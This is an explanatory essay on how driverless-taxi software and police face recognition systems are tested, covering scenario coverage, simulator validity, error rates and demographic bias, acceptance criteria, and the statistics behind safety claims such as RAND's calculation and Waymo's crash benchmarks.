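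The operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of scenarios to test, since a taxi that never drives at night needs few night tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls this a filtering role. But the ODD also includes bad behaviour by other road users. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), guidance from the French transport ministry's DGITM, includes a sudden crossing in the scenario catalogue if it is reasonably foreseeable, even though the car will not avoid every collision.

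The Commission's rules make the same allowance. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

Whether a car passes can depend on a few metres' difference in how far ahead the pedestrian comes into view. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and, as the Commission assumes for a related requirement, needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². If the pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car stops about half a metre short of her. At 15 metres, it hits her at about 27 km/h, which still satisfies the rule. At 12 metres, it hits her at about 34 km/h and fails.

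Distance is only one of the parameters that vary. If testers allow five values for each of ten parameters, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible concrete scenarios.

| Parameter added | Concrete scenarios so far |
|---|---|
| Car's speed | 5 |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 25 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 125 |
| Pedestrian's height | 625 |
| Clothing | 3,125 |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 15,625 |
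| Size of the van | 78,125 |
| Light | 390,625 |
| Rain or fog | 1,953,125 |
| Grip of the road | 9,765,625 |

At ten minutes a run, testing every combination on a track would take about 186 years for just one pedestrian and one van. A thousand simulators, each taking 30 seconds a run, would finish in under four days. Adding an eleventh parameter, such as the position of an oncoming cyclist, would multiply both times by five.

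Testers can reduce the number of runs to a few dozen in this example by testing every pair of values together at least once. They may then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a dark coat and a short pedestrian. *A Graph-based Framework* reports an earlier finding that such selection methods lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

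Most of the runs take place in simulation, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on how closely the simulator matches real traffic. The simulator needs models of the car's brakes and tyres, of how other road users move and of what the sensors detect, and any of these models can be wrong.

Some simulators leave out the camera and give the driving software the true position of every object. These can test the decision to brake, but not whether the perception network would detect a pedestrian. Others render the scene and feed the images to the network. This tests perception too, but rendered images differ from real ones, which introduces a distribution shift.

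The Commission requires makers to state the simulator's scope, show that the simulator is valid for the scenario concerned and compare its results with physical tests. For the parked van, engineers would run the same concrete scenarios on the track and in the simulator, then compare when the car detects the dummy, when it brakes and how fast it is moving at impact.

Small simulator errors can change a test result. Suppose the simulated car detects the pedestrian a tenth of a second earlier than the real car would. In the 15-metre case, the real car would hit her at 30.3 km/h instead of 26.5 km/h. It would have slowed by only 19.7 km/h, so it would fail a test that it passed in simulation. An assessor therefore needs to know how large the simulator's errors are near the pass mark, not just on average.

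*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), official guidance on the EU rules, separates verification of the simulator from validation. Engineers verify the simulator by checking that it computes its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that those equations describe real streets well enough. A car can't be approved on simulation alone, even if the simulator has been validated. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests, and it chooses the parameter combinations, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for particular values.

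### The UN rules and the industry's objection

In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported new international rules for automated driving systems from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the main forum for vehicle regulation. Makers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, adds that makers must describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic in the operational design domain (ODD), and combine simulation with track and real-world testing.

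The draft set no numerical performance thresholds. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough).

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, invited comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the cars sold in the US, supported ratification but had two complaints about testing. It called the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they extended to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and did not specify how many scenarios would be enough, leaving makers with "an infinite test space".

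The industry wants less detail in one complaint and more in the other, but the two are consistent because it wants a fixed target and freedom in how to reach it. However, nobody seems to know what the target should be. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviews research on testing driving systems and includes practitioners' assessments of how useful the findings were to them. Defining coverage targets was among the main challenges. A fixed list of scenarios would also tempt makers to tune their cars to it. The complaint about staff qualifications is stronger, since a simulator's accuracy doesn't depend on who runs it. Still, an assessor who can't repeat millions of runs has to judge the maker's process, which includes the competence of its staff.

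The Alliance also saw little benefit in requiring more detail about the ODD than ISO 34503 does. It argued that makers already have a reason to define the domain precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate. That is true, but a wider domain also brings in more passengers. Some of the missing detail may come from the official guidance on the rules, which was still a draft in autumn 2026. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the guidance's possible adoption.

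### The premises of the coverage argument

To conclude that a self-driving taxi that passes every test will be safe throughout its stated operating conditions, an assessor has to accept that the maker has described those conditions fully, the test scenarios represent them, the simulator is accurate, and the car can detect when it is outside them.

**The description is complete.** Christensen and colleagues doubt that experts can write a complete description in advance, especially of how parameters interact when they depend on something as complicated as weather. They propose building the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition $i$ gets a similarity function $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 if a new condition $x$ is identical to it and falls towards 0 as the two become less alike. The overall membership score is

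$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and $x$ is inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold $\zeta$. If a new approach to a runway has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two recorded approaches and none to the rest, its score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

This captures interactions that no one wrote down, but only between parameters that someone thought to record. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. More data about speed and weather would not have revealed the omission. The Commission now lists such crossings among its examples of events that manufacturers should consider.

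**The scenarios represent the domain.** Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining expert analysis with recordings of driving and accidents. When the existing parameters can't describe a real event, the maker adds a new one and generates further combinations. Unlikely scenarios stay in the analysis, marked as implausible, so that nobody drops them unnoticed. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the guidance doesn't explain how to turn the result into a finite catalogue of tests.

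The review *From Research to Practice* included only one study on the completeness of tests for end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles the whole task from sensor data to driving. The study's method learns from real recordings of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, which parameter values tend to occur together, and then generates plausible variations. For instance, rain, umbrellas and poor grip often coincide, so testing them separately would miss a common situation. The review concludes that the method makes coverage more systematic but does not guarantee completeness.

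Testing by scenario in simulation assumes that the simulator is accurate. Makers most need simulation for scenarios that are too dangerous or difficult to stage, and these have the fewest physical results for comparison. A simulator that matches the track on a dry afternoon may still be wrong about low sun on a wet road, so the assessor has to judge how far its accuracy extends beyond the conditions in which it was checked.

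**The car detects when it leaves the domain.** It can establish the time and place with a clock and a satellite receiver. Fog is harder to detect, because the car relies partly on a camera to determine whether that camera's view is still clear enough. In Christensen and colleagues' method, the developer sets the threshold $\zeta$ by deciding how often the monitor may wrongly exclude acceptable conditions. A high threshold would make a taxi stop needlessly, and a stationary taxi is itself a hazard. The Commission therefore also requires tests to confirm that cars do not block lanes by stopping too often.

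These premises can fail together, because an engineer who overlooks a condition will leave it out of the ODD, the scenarios and the simulator, and will not build a monitor for it. Someone from outside the company may be more likely to notice the omission. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed a clarification of the UN rules, *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios*, under which assessors could identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, including some at the edge of the ODD or beyond it.

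## Error rates, thresholds and unequal accuracy

Even when used within its stated conditions, a face search will sometimes return the wrong person or miss the person it should find. Assessors measure these mistakes with four error rates.

| Task | Accepting the wrong person | Missing the right person |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | False match rate: share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold | False non-match rate: share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that fall below the threshold |
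| One-to-many search | False positive identification rate: share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match | False negative identification rate: share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them |

Laboratories often publish the true positive identification rate instead, which is 100% minus the false negative identification rate.

All four rates depend on the threshold. If a comparison gives a score $s$ and the threshold is $t$, then

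$$\text{FMR}(t) = \Pr(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = \Pr(s < t \mid \text{same person}).$$

Raising $t$ makes false matches rarer and missed matches more common. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives an example from the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not.

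| Threshold | Missed, though in the database | Matched, though not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is worthwhile here because the software finds many more people and makes few extra false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one more person in a hundred, and the software then returns the wrong person in about a third of the searches that should return no match. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with the results.

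### From one comparison to a whole database

A search of a large database gives a stranger many chances to match. If each comparison has a false match rate of $f$, the chance that none of $N$ comparisons produces a false match is $(1-f)^N$, so the false positive identification rate is approximately

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

With a false match rate $f$ of one in a million, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is about 1% when the number of records $N$ is 10,000, and 63% when it is a million. When this chance is small, it is approximately $Nf$, so a watchlist a tenth of the size produces about a tenth of the false alerts.

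The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and carries the same risk, but some faces resemble many others. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a false match rate of one in 10,000 and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is still one in a million, but a search of 10,000 records goes wrong only 0.63% of the time, and always for the same few people. The formula therefore overstates how many searches fail and does not show whom the failures affect.

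The formula can also understate the risk, because developers may measure $f$ on random pairs of people, who often differ in sex, age and ethnicity. A young man compared with a watchlist of young men will have a higher false match rate. The formula fails for software that adjusts its scores to the size of the database, and it does not apply to a search without a threshold, which always returns someone.

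### Twenty wanted people in a crowd

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of those 20, producing 18 true alerts. If the false positive identification rate is 0.1%, the other 99,980 people trigger about 100 false alerts, and only 15% of all alerts are correct. If the rate is 0.01%, there are about 10 false alerts, and 64% of all alerts are correct.

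A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system with the 0.1% rate leaves 99.9% of innocent passers-by alone, even though it picks out five out of six people wrongly among those it flags. The rate is realistic. The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to police in England and Wales, suggests keeping the false positive identification rate of live cameras below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, so this system would be right at the limit.

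The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people pass by. If only two did, the better system would produce about 10 false alerts and fewer than two true ones, even though its error rates would be unchanged.

### How laboratories measure the rates

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes between technology, scenario and operational evaluations. In a technology evaluation, testers run the software on stored pictures or video. They can repeat the test exactly and give every product the same images, but they learn little about how people behave in front of the camera. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a simulated setting, such as a mock passport gate. An operational evaluation measures the system where it is actually used, with the people who happen to be there.

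Operational evaluations are the most realistic, but missed matches are hard to count in them. Police may discover a false alert when they stop the person, but nobody notices when a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert. Testers can get around this by putting volunteers' photographs on the watchlist and sending the volunteers through the crowd.

NIST runs the best-known technology evaluations. Developers send in their software, and NIST tests it on large collections of official photographs that the developers don't have. A 2026 review of the NIST results by the Federation of American Scientists concludes that error rates in controlled settings have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, but that higher accuracy has not removed the differences between demographic groups. Those differences may be larger for surveillance pictures than those measured in the standard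 tests.

NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported in 2019 that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Newer software has narrowed some of these gaps. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the NIST figures for Cognitec, which supplies the Police National Database's search software. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024.

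### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

In 2021, London's Metropolitan Police obtained funding to test its face recognition software, made by NEC, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out the tests. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the results for live cameras. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the system produced very few false positives and showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex.

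The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the laboratory reused the recordings to test a rival product. The recordings show 401 volunteers (extras, actors and police cadets) walking through real crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most walked past the cameras ten times, which gave 3,988 chances to recognise someone. Although the video was filmed on real streets, this was a technology evaluation because the laboratory ran the software on stored recordings.

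The test compared the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photographs, far more than police put on a live watchlist, and then scaled down the number of false alerts in proportion to the size of a smaller watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the software detected 89% of the volunteers when their own photographs were on the list. The estimated false positive identification rate was 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for one of 1,800. In the street example, the larger watchlist would produce about 18 false alerts and 18 true ones.

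Several conditions favoured the software. All five days were bright and sunny, the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, so ageing was not a factor. Even so, the detection rate ranged from 84% to 93% across deployments. Detection would be harder on a winter evening, with people in hoods and a custody photograph from eight years ago.

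At a threshold of 55, the software produced seven false alerts, which involved three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because differences between groups were not statistically significant, but seven alerts are too few to reveal a difference unless it is very large. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, about 16 of them for Black women and none for white volunteers, and the difference was statistically significant.

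Under the laboratory's criteria, a system can pass if the differences are either not statistically significant or too small to matter in practice. The significance criterion makes a test with fewer volunteers easier to pass. For Black women, the estimated rate at a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 is about 1 in 1,200, just inside the College of Policing's limit. The standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could well exceed that limit.

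Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, had said that it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Campaigners pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Thresholds do not carry over between products. The laboratory examined Corsight's scores at thresholds from 35 to 70, so a threshold of 0.6 on that scale would accept nearly every comparison as a match.

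After pausing its use of the cameras, Essex Police (2026) published an explanation of the laboratory's test and another study. It wrote that neither had found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, although both had found disparities in correct identifications. The claim about false identifications is true of the laboratory's test only at thresholds of 55 and above.

### The Police National Database

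The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Police across the UK search it with pictures from street cameras, phones and social media, about 25,000 times a month according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. At the time of the laboratory's 2025 test, police were using software that Cognitec had released in 2020 and had since updated several times.

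With no threshold set, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the test database. The problem was false matches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rates were as follows.

| Group | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
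| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate was also higher for women than for men, and for people under 42 than for older people. At 0.85 the differences were not statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false positives. But the stricter setting brought a different inequality. The software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

These figures show a difference between the groups, but not its exact size. The white rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as happens when a single person accounts for all of a group's false positives. A second such white person would have halved the ratio between the groups.

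The test database also contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, about 30,000 photographs of each. Real custody photographs are probably mostly of white men. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so a white man would have many more potential lookalikes in the real database than in the test. The gap between groups could therefore be narrower in real use, even though false positives of every kind should be more common among 19 million photographs than among 180,000.

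#### The stricter threshold and its reversal

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what happened. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

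It would be useful to know how many of the lost leads were false. Suppose that police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, and that the stricter threshold performed as 0.9 did in the laboratory's test, finding 92% of the people who were in the database, with no false positives. Then about 15% of the people police searched for would have been in the database. At the old threshold, 56% of searches returned a possible match, so nearly three quarters of those searches would have returned only the wrong people.

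The police pictures were probably much worse than the laboratory's. If so, many true matches would also have scored below the stricter threshold, and the forces' complaint would be much more reasonable. The published figures don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate correct matches from incorrect ones, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use. The council's documents describe both a significant reduction in bias and "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

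The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only a week before the Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for "urgent clarity". The police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee police forces, attributed the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case to "luck" rather than "design", according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025).

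The Home Office replied that trained staff examine every possible match before anyone acts on it. It asked the police inspectorate to review how well such safeguards work. By March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, was still discussing the matter with the Home Office. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist.

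#### The replacement

The Home Office had already bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and pictures. The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for two different people was 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the software therefore found every person and produced no false positives in any group.

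This is a large improvement on the old software, but the test used easy pictures, most of which showed a sharp, front-facing face with about 200 pixels between the eyes. With poorer pictures, police might lower the threshold to find more people. At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned false positives for 9.1% of searches using pictures of Black women and 3.2% of those using pictures of white women. At that setting, the overall difference between ethnic groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference by age was significant. The laboratory also found the perfect range of thresholds in the same data it used to measure the errors, so a new set of faces would be a fairer test.

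A Home Office spokesperson told journalists that the new software had "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* of the test of the old software is more careful, describing a product that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Whether the old software's performance varies significantly between demographic groups depends on the setting.

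The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests police were still using the old software during the inspection. The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and the laboratory's tests had included nothing like these.

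The same month, the government announced a new oversight body for police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes giving it powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, but the plan still needs legislation.

### Children and darker-skinned pedestrians

For a pedestrian detector, the more dangerous error is a miss, and a detector can miss some groups of people more often than others. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), labelled pedestrians in a large set of American street images by skin tone. The detectors they tested did worse on people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor how much of the person was hidden explained the difference.

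Later research found a larger gap by age. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version of the study also emphasised a gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, but the later version focuses on age.

Size probably explains part of the age gap. A child 1.1 metres tall looks as small to a camera at 25 metres as a 1.75-metre adult does at 40. If the detector needs a certain number of pixels, a car travelling at 50 km/h will detect the child about a second later than the adult. This does not excuse the gap, since children are also harder for human drivers to see and more likely to run into the road.

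These results may not apply to a modern driverless taxi. Both studies tested research detectors on camera images, whereas many taxis also use radar and lidar and follow a pedestrian through many frames. Radar does not register skin colour, so it should reduce the gap between skin tones more than the gap between adults and children, who are small targets for every sensor. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) reports high miss rates for small and partly hidden pedestrians, which suggests that newer detectors still have difficulty detecting small people. Makers rarely publish miss rates by age or skin tone, so outsiders can't check whether their taxis have the same gaps.

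Vehicle tests cover age to a limited extent. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, uses adult and child dummies, as does the emergency-braking rule NHTSA adopted in 2024. These tests can show that a car brakes for a particular child-sized dummy, but not how often it fails to detect children. Testers would need more than a thousand trials with each group to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles specify how fast the test pedestrian may walk, but set no limit on how much miss rates may differ by age or skin tone.

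### Equal rates and unequal burdens

Even if a supplier's system had the same error rates for every group at the same threshold, some groups could still suffer more from the errors, because the number of errors also depends on how often the police search for or scan each group.

South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025 but about 7% of the population. A resident from an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely to be scanned as a white resident. If error rates were the same for both groups, that resident would also be about four times as likely to get a false match, and better software would not change that ratio. Officers made only 271 scans that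 year, and may have had good reasons for many of them.

A false match in a search of the Police National Database harms a person whose photograph is on file, who becomes a possible suspect, while the person in the picture remains unknown and goes free. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the ethnicity and sex of the people who would be falsely matched if the searches had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as recent arrests. The test database had equal numbers of each group.

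| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

The threshold reduces the number of false candidates from every group, although it moves most groups' shares of those candidates further from their shares of arrests. Every search for someone who is not in the database returns a stranger without the threshold, but only 13% do with it. Out of 1,000 such searches, the number that put a Black woman at the top of the list falls from about 40 to 12, and the number for white men falls from about 470 to 38. Removing the threshold would therefore leave Black women worse off, although someone who looked only at the shares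 might conclude that the police should remove it.

Even when the police scan two groups equally often, equal error rates do not make alerts equally reliable. Suppose that 50,000 people from each of two groups pass a camera, and that 15 people in the first group and 5 in the second are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of the people on the watchlist and has a false positive identification rate of 0.01% for both groups. Each group gets about five false alerts, but these make up about 27% of all alerts in the first group and about 53% in the second. An officer who treats every alert alike will be wrong about twice as often when stopping people from the second group.

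The police could make the alerts equally reliable by setting a higher threshold for the group with fewer wanted people. The false positive rates would then be unequal, the system would probably miss more wanted people in that group, and the software would have to classify every passer-by's ethnicity before applying a threshold.

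## How safe is safe enough, and how much evidence shows it

Deciding whether to use a system requires both its error rates and an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or error at which it counts as fit for use. For example, the College of Policing suggests that live cameras should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Tests can show whether a system meets that limit, but choosing the limit means deciding how much harm to tolerate.

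ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the "validation target", which is the amount of evidence needed to argue that a system meets that criterion. For a driverless taxi, the criterion might be a maximum number of deaths per million hours, and the target a number of hours driven without a death. Stricter criteria require larger targets, and the strictest criteria in use require more evidence than anyone can collect by testing.

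### Criteria in use

Aviation has the strictest numerical target. Under the European and US rules for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which the authorities interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. According to official guidance, regulators based this figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion hours.

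The UN rules for driverless vehicles describe the required level of safety instead of giving a number. According to UN News, a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver; the draft said that driver must also be "careful". The EU's 2022 approval rules let manufacturers set their own criterion but suggest, in a footnote, a rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles.

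A third kind of criterion compares a system with actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took this approach, concluding that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks".

Researchers running medical trials often set goals for sensitivity and specificity before collecting data. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears.

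No jurisdiction appears to set a legal maximum for false matches in police face searches. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, and the College of Policing's limit is only guidance and covers only live cameras. The FBI set a criterion for its own search system, but only for missed matches. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), when the right person was in the database, the system had to include them in a list of 50 candidates at least 85% of the time. The FBI had not tested how often the system returned the wrong people.

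### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

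If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, the old software of the UK's Police National Database returned no false positives at a threshold of 0.9 in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the test database. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3/3,914, or about 1 in 1,300. It could be somewhat higher, because searches with several pictures of the same volunteer are not independent.

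The same rule shows how much failure-free use each criterion would need.

| Criterion | Failure-free use needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Live face cameras: 1 stranger in 1,000 wrongly flagged | 3,000 strangers |
| Average US driving: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| EU suggestion for driverless vehicles: one death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours |
| Aviation: one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

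A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to complete the last of these tests, and longer if a single failure occurred.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to have several teams write the same program and use the result that most of the versions produce. But experiments had found that programs written by separate teams, like similar networks, tend to fail on the same inputs. To claim billion-hour reliability, engineers would have to show that these shared failures are equally rare, which takes as much testing as a single program would.

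Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for $T$ hours without a failure. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the program survives another $t$ hours is

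$$R(t) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Most of anyone's confidence that a program will run for a billion hours must therefore come from sources other than the test, such as the quality of the design or experience with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini considered these sources and found none that could justify so much confidence. Aviation authorities therefore regulate how engineers develop and check software, rather than asking for a measured failure rate.

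The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. For a trained network, the first assumption can fail because of distribution shift, and the second fails whenever the developer updates the network.

### The RAND calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier:

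$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

To show that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. If one person died during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. To have a good chance of showing that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than human drivers', it would need about 11 billion miles, because a difference that small is hard to distinguish from luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they put cars on the market.

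Minor collisions happen far more often than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. A large difference from human drivers also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo used minor collisions to track its progress after only 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board. But minor collisions are good evidence about deaths only if whatever reduces minor collisions also reduces deaths, and many fatal crashes involve speeding or alcohol, which matter less in minor collisions.

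### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That rate is 82% lower and amounts to about 182 crashes over the full distance, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

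Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis operate, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash in police records but involves two drivers. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing the taxis with the lower number would make them look worse than they are.

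Next, the company adjusts for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Finally, it gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense areas where human drivers crash more often.

Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of 182, the interval runs from about 157 to 210, or a reduction of 79% to 85%, so chance cannot explain the result. But the calculation assumes that the benchmark is exact, and the main objections are to the benchmark.

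#### Unreported crashes and easier roads

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%.

The choice of roads has a larger effect. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a human rate of 1.27 there. The study covers the whole urban area, does not weight it by where the taxis drive and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Without that last adjustment, Waymo's benchmark would still be more than three times as high.

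Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a driver in a city centre faces more hazards than one in a suburb. But it makes much of the reported 90% reduction in San Francisco depend on a statistical model of how dangerous each district is.

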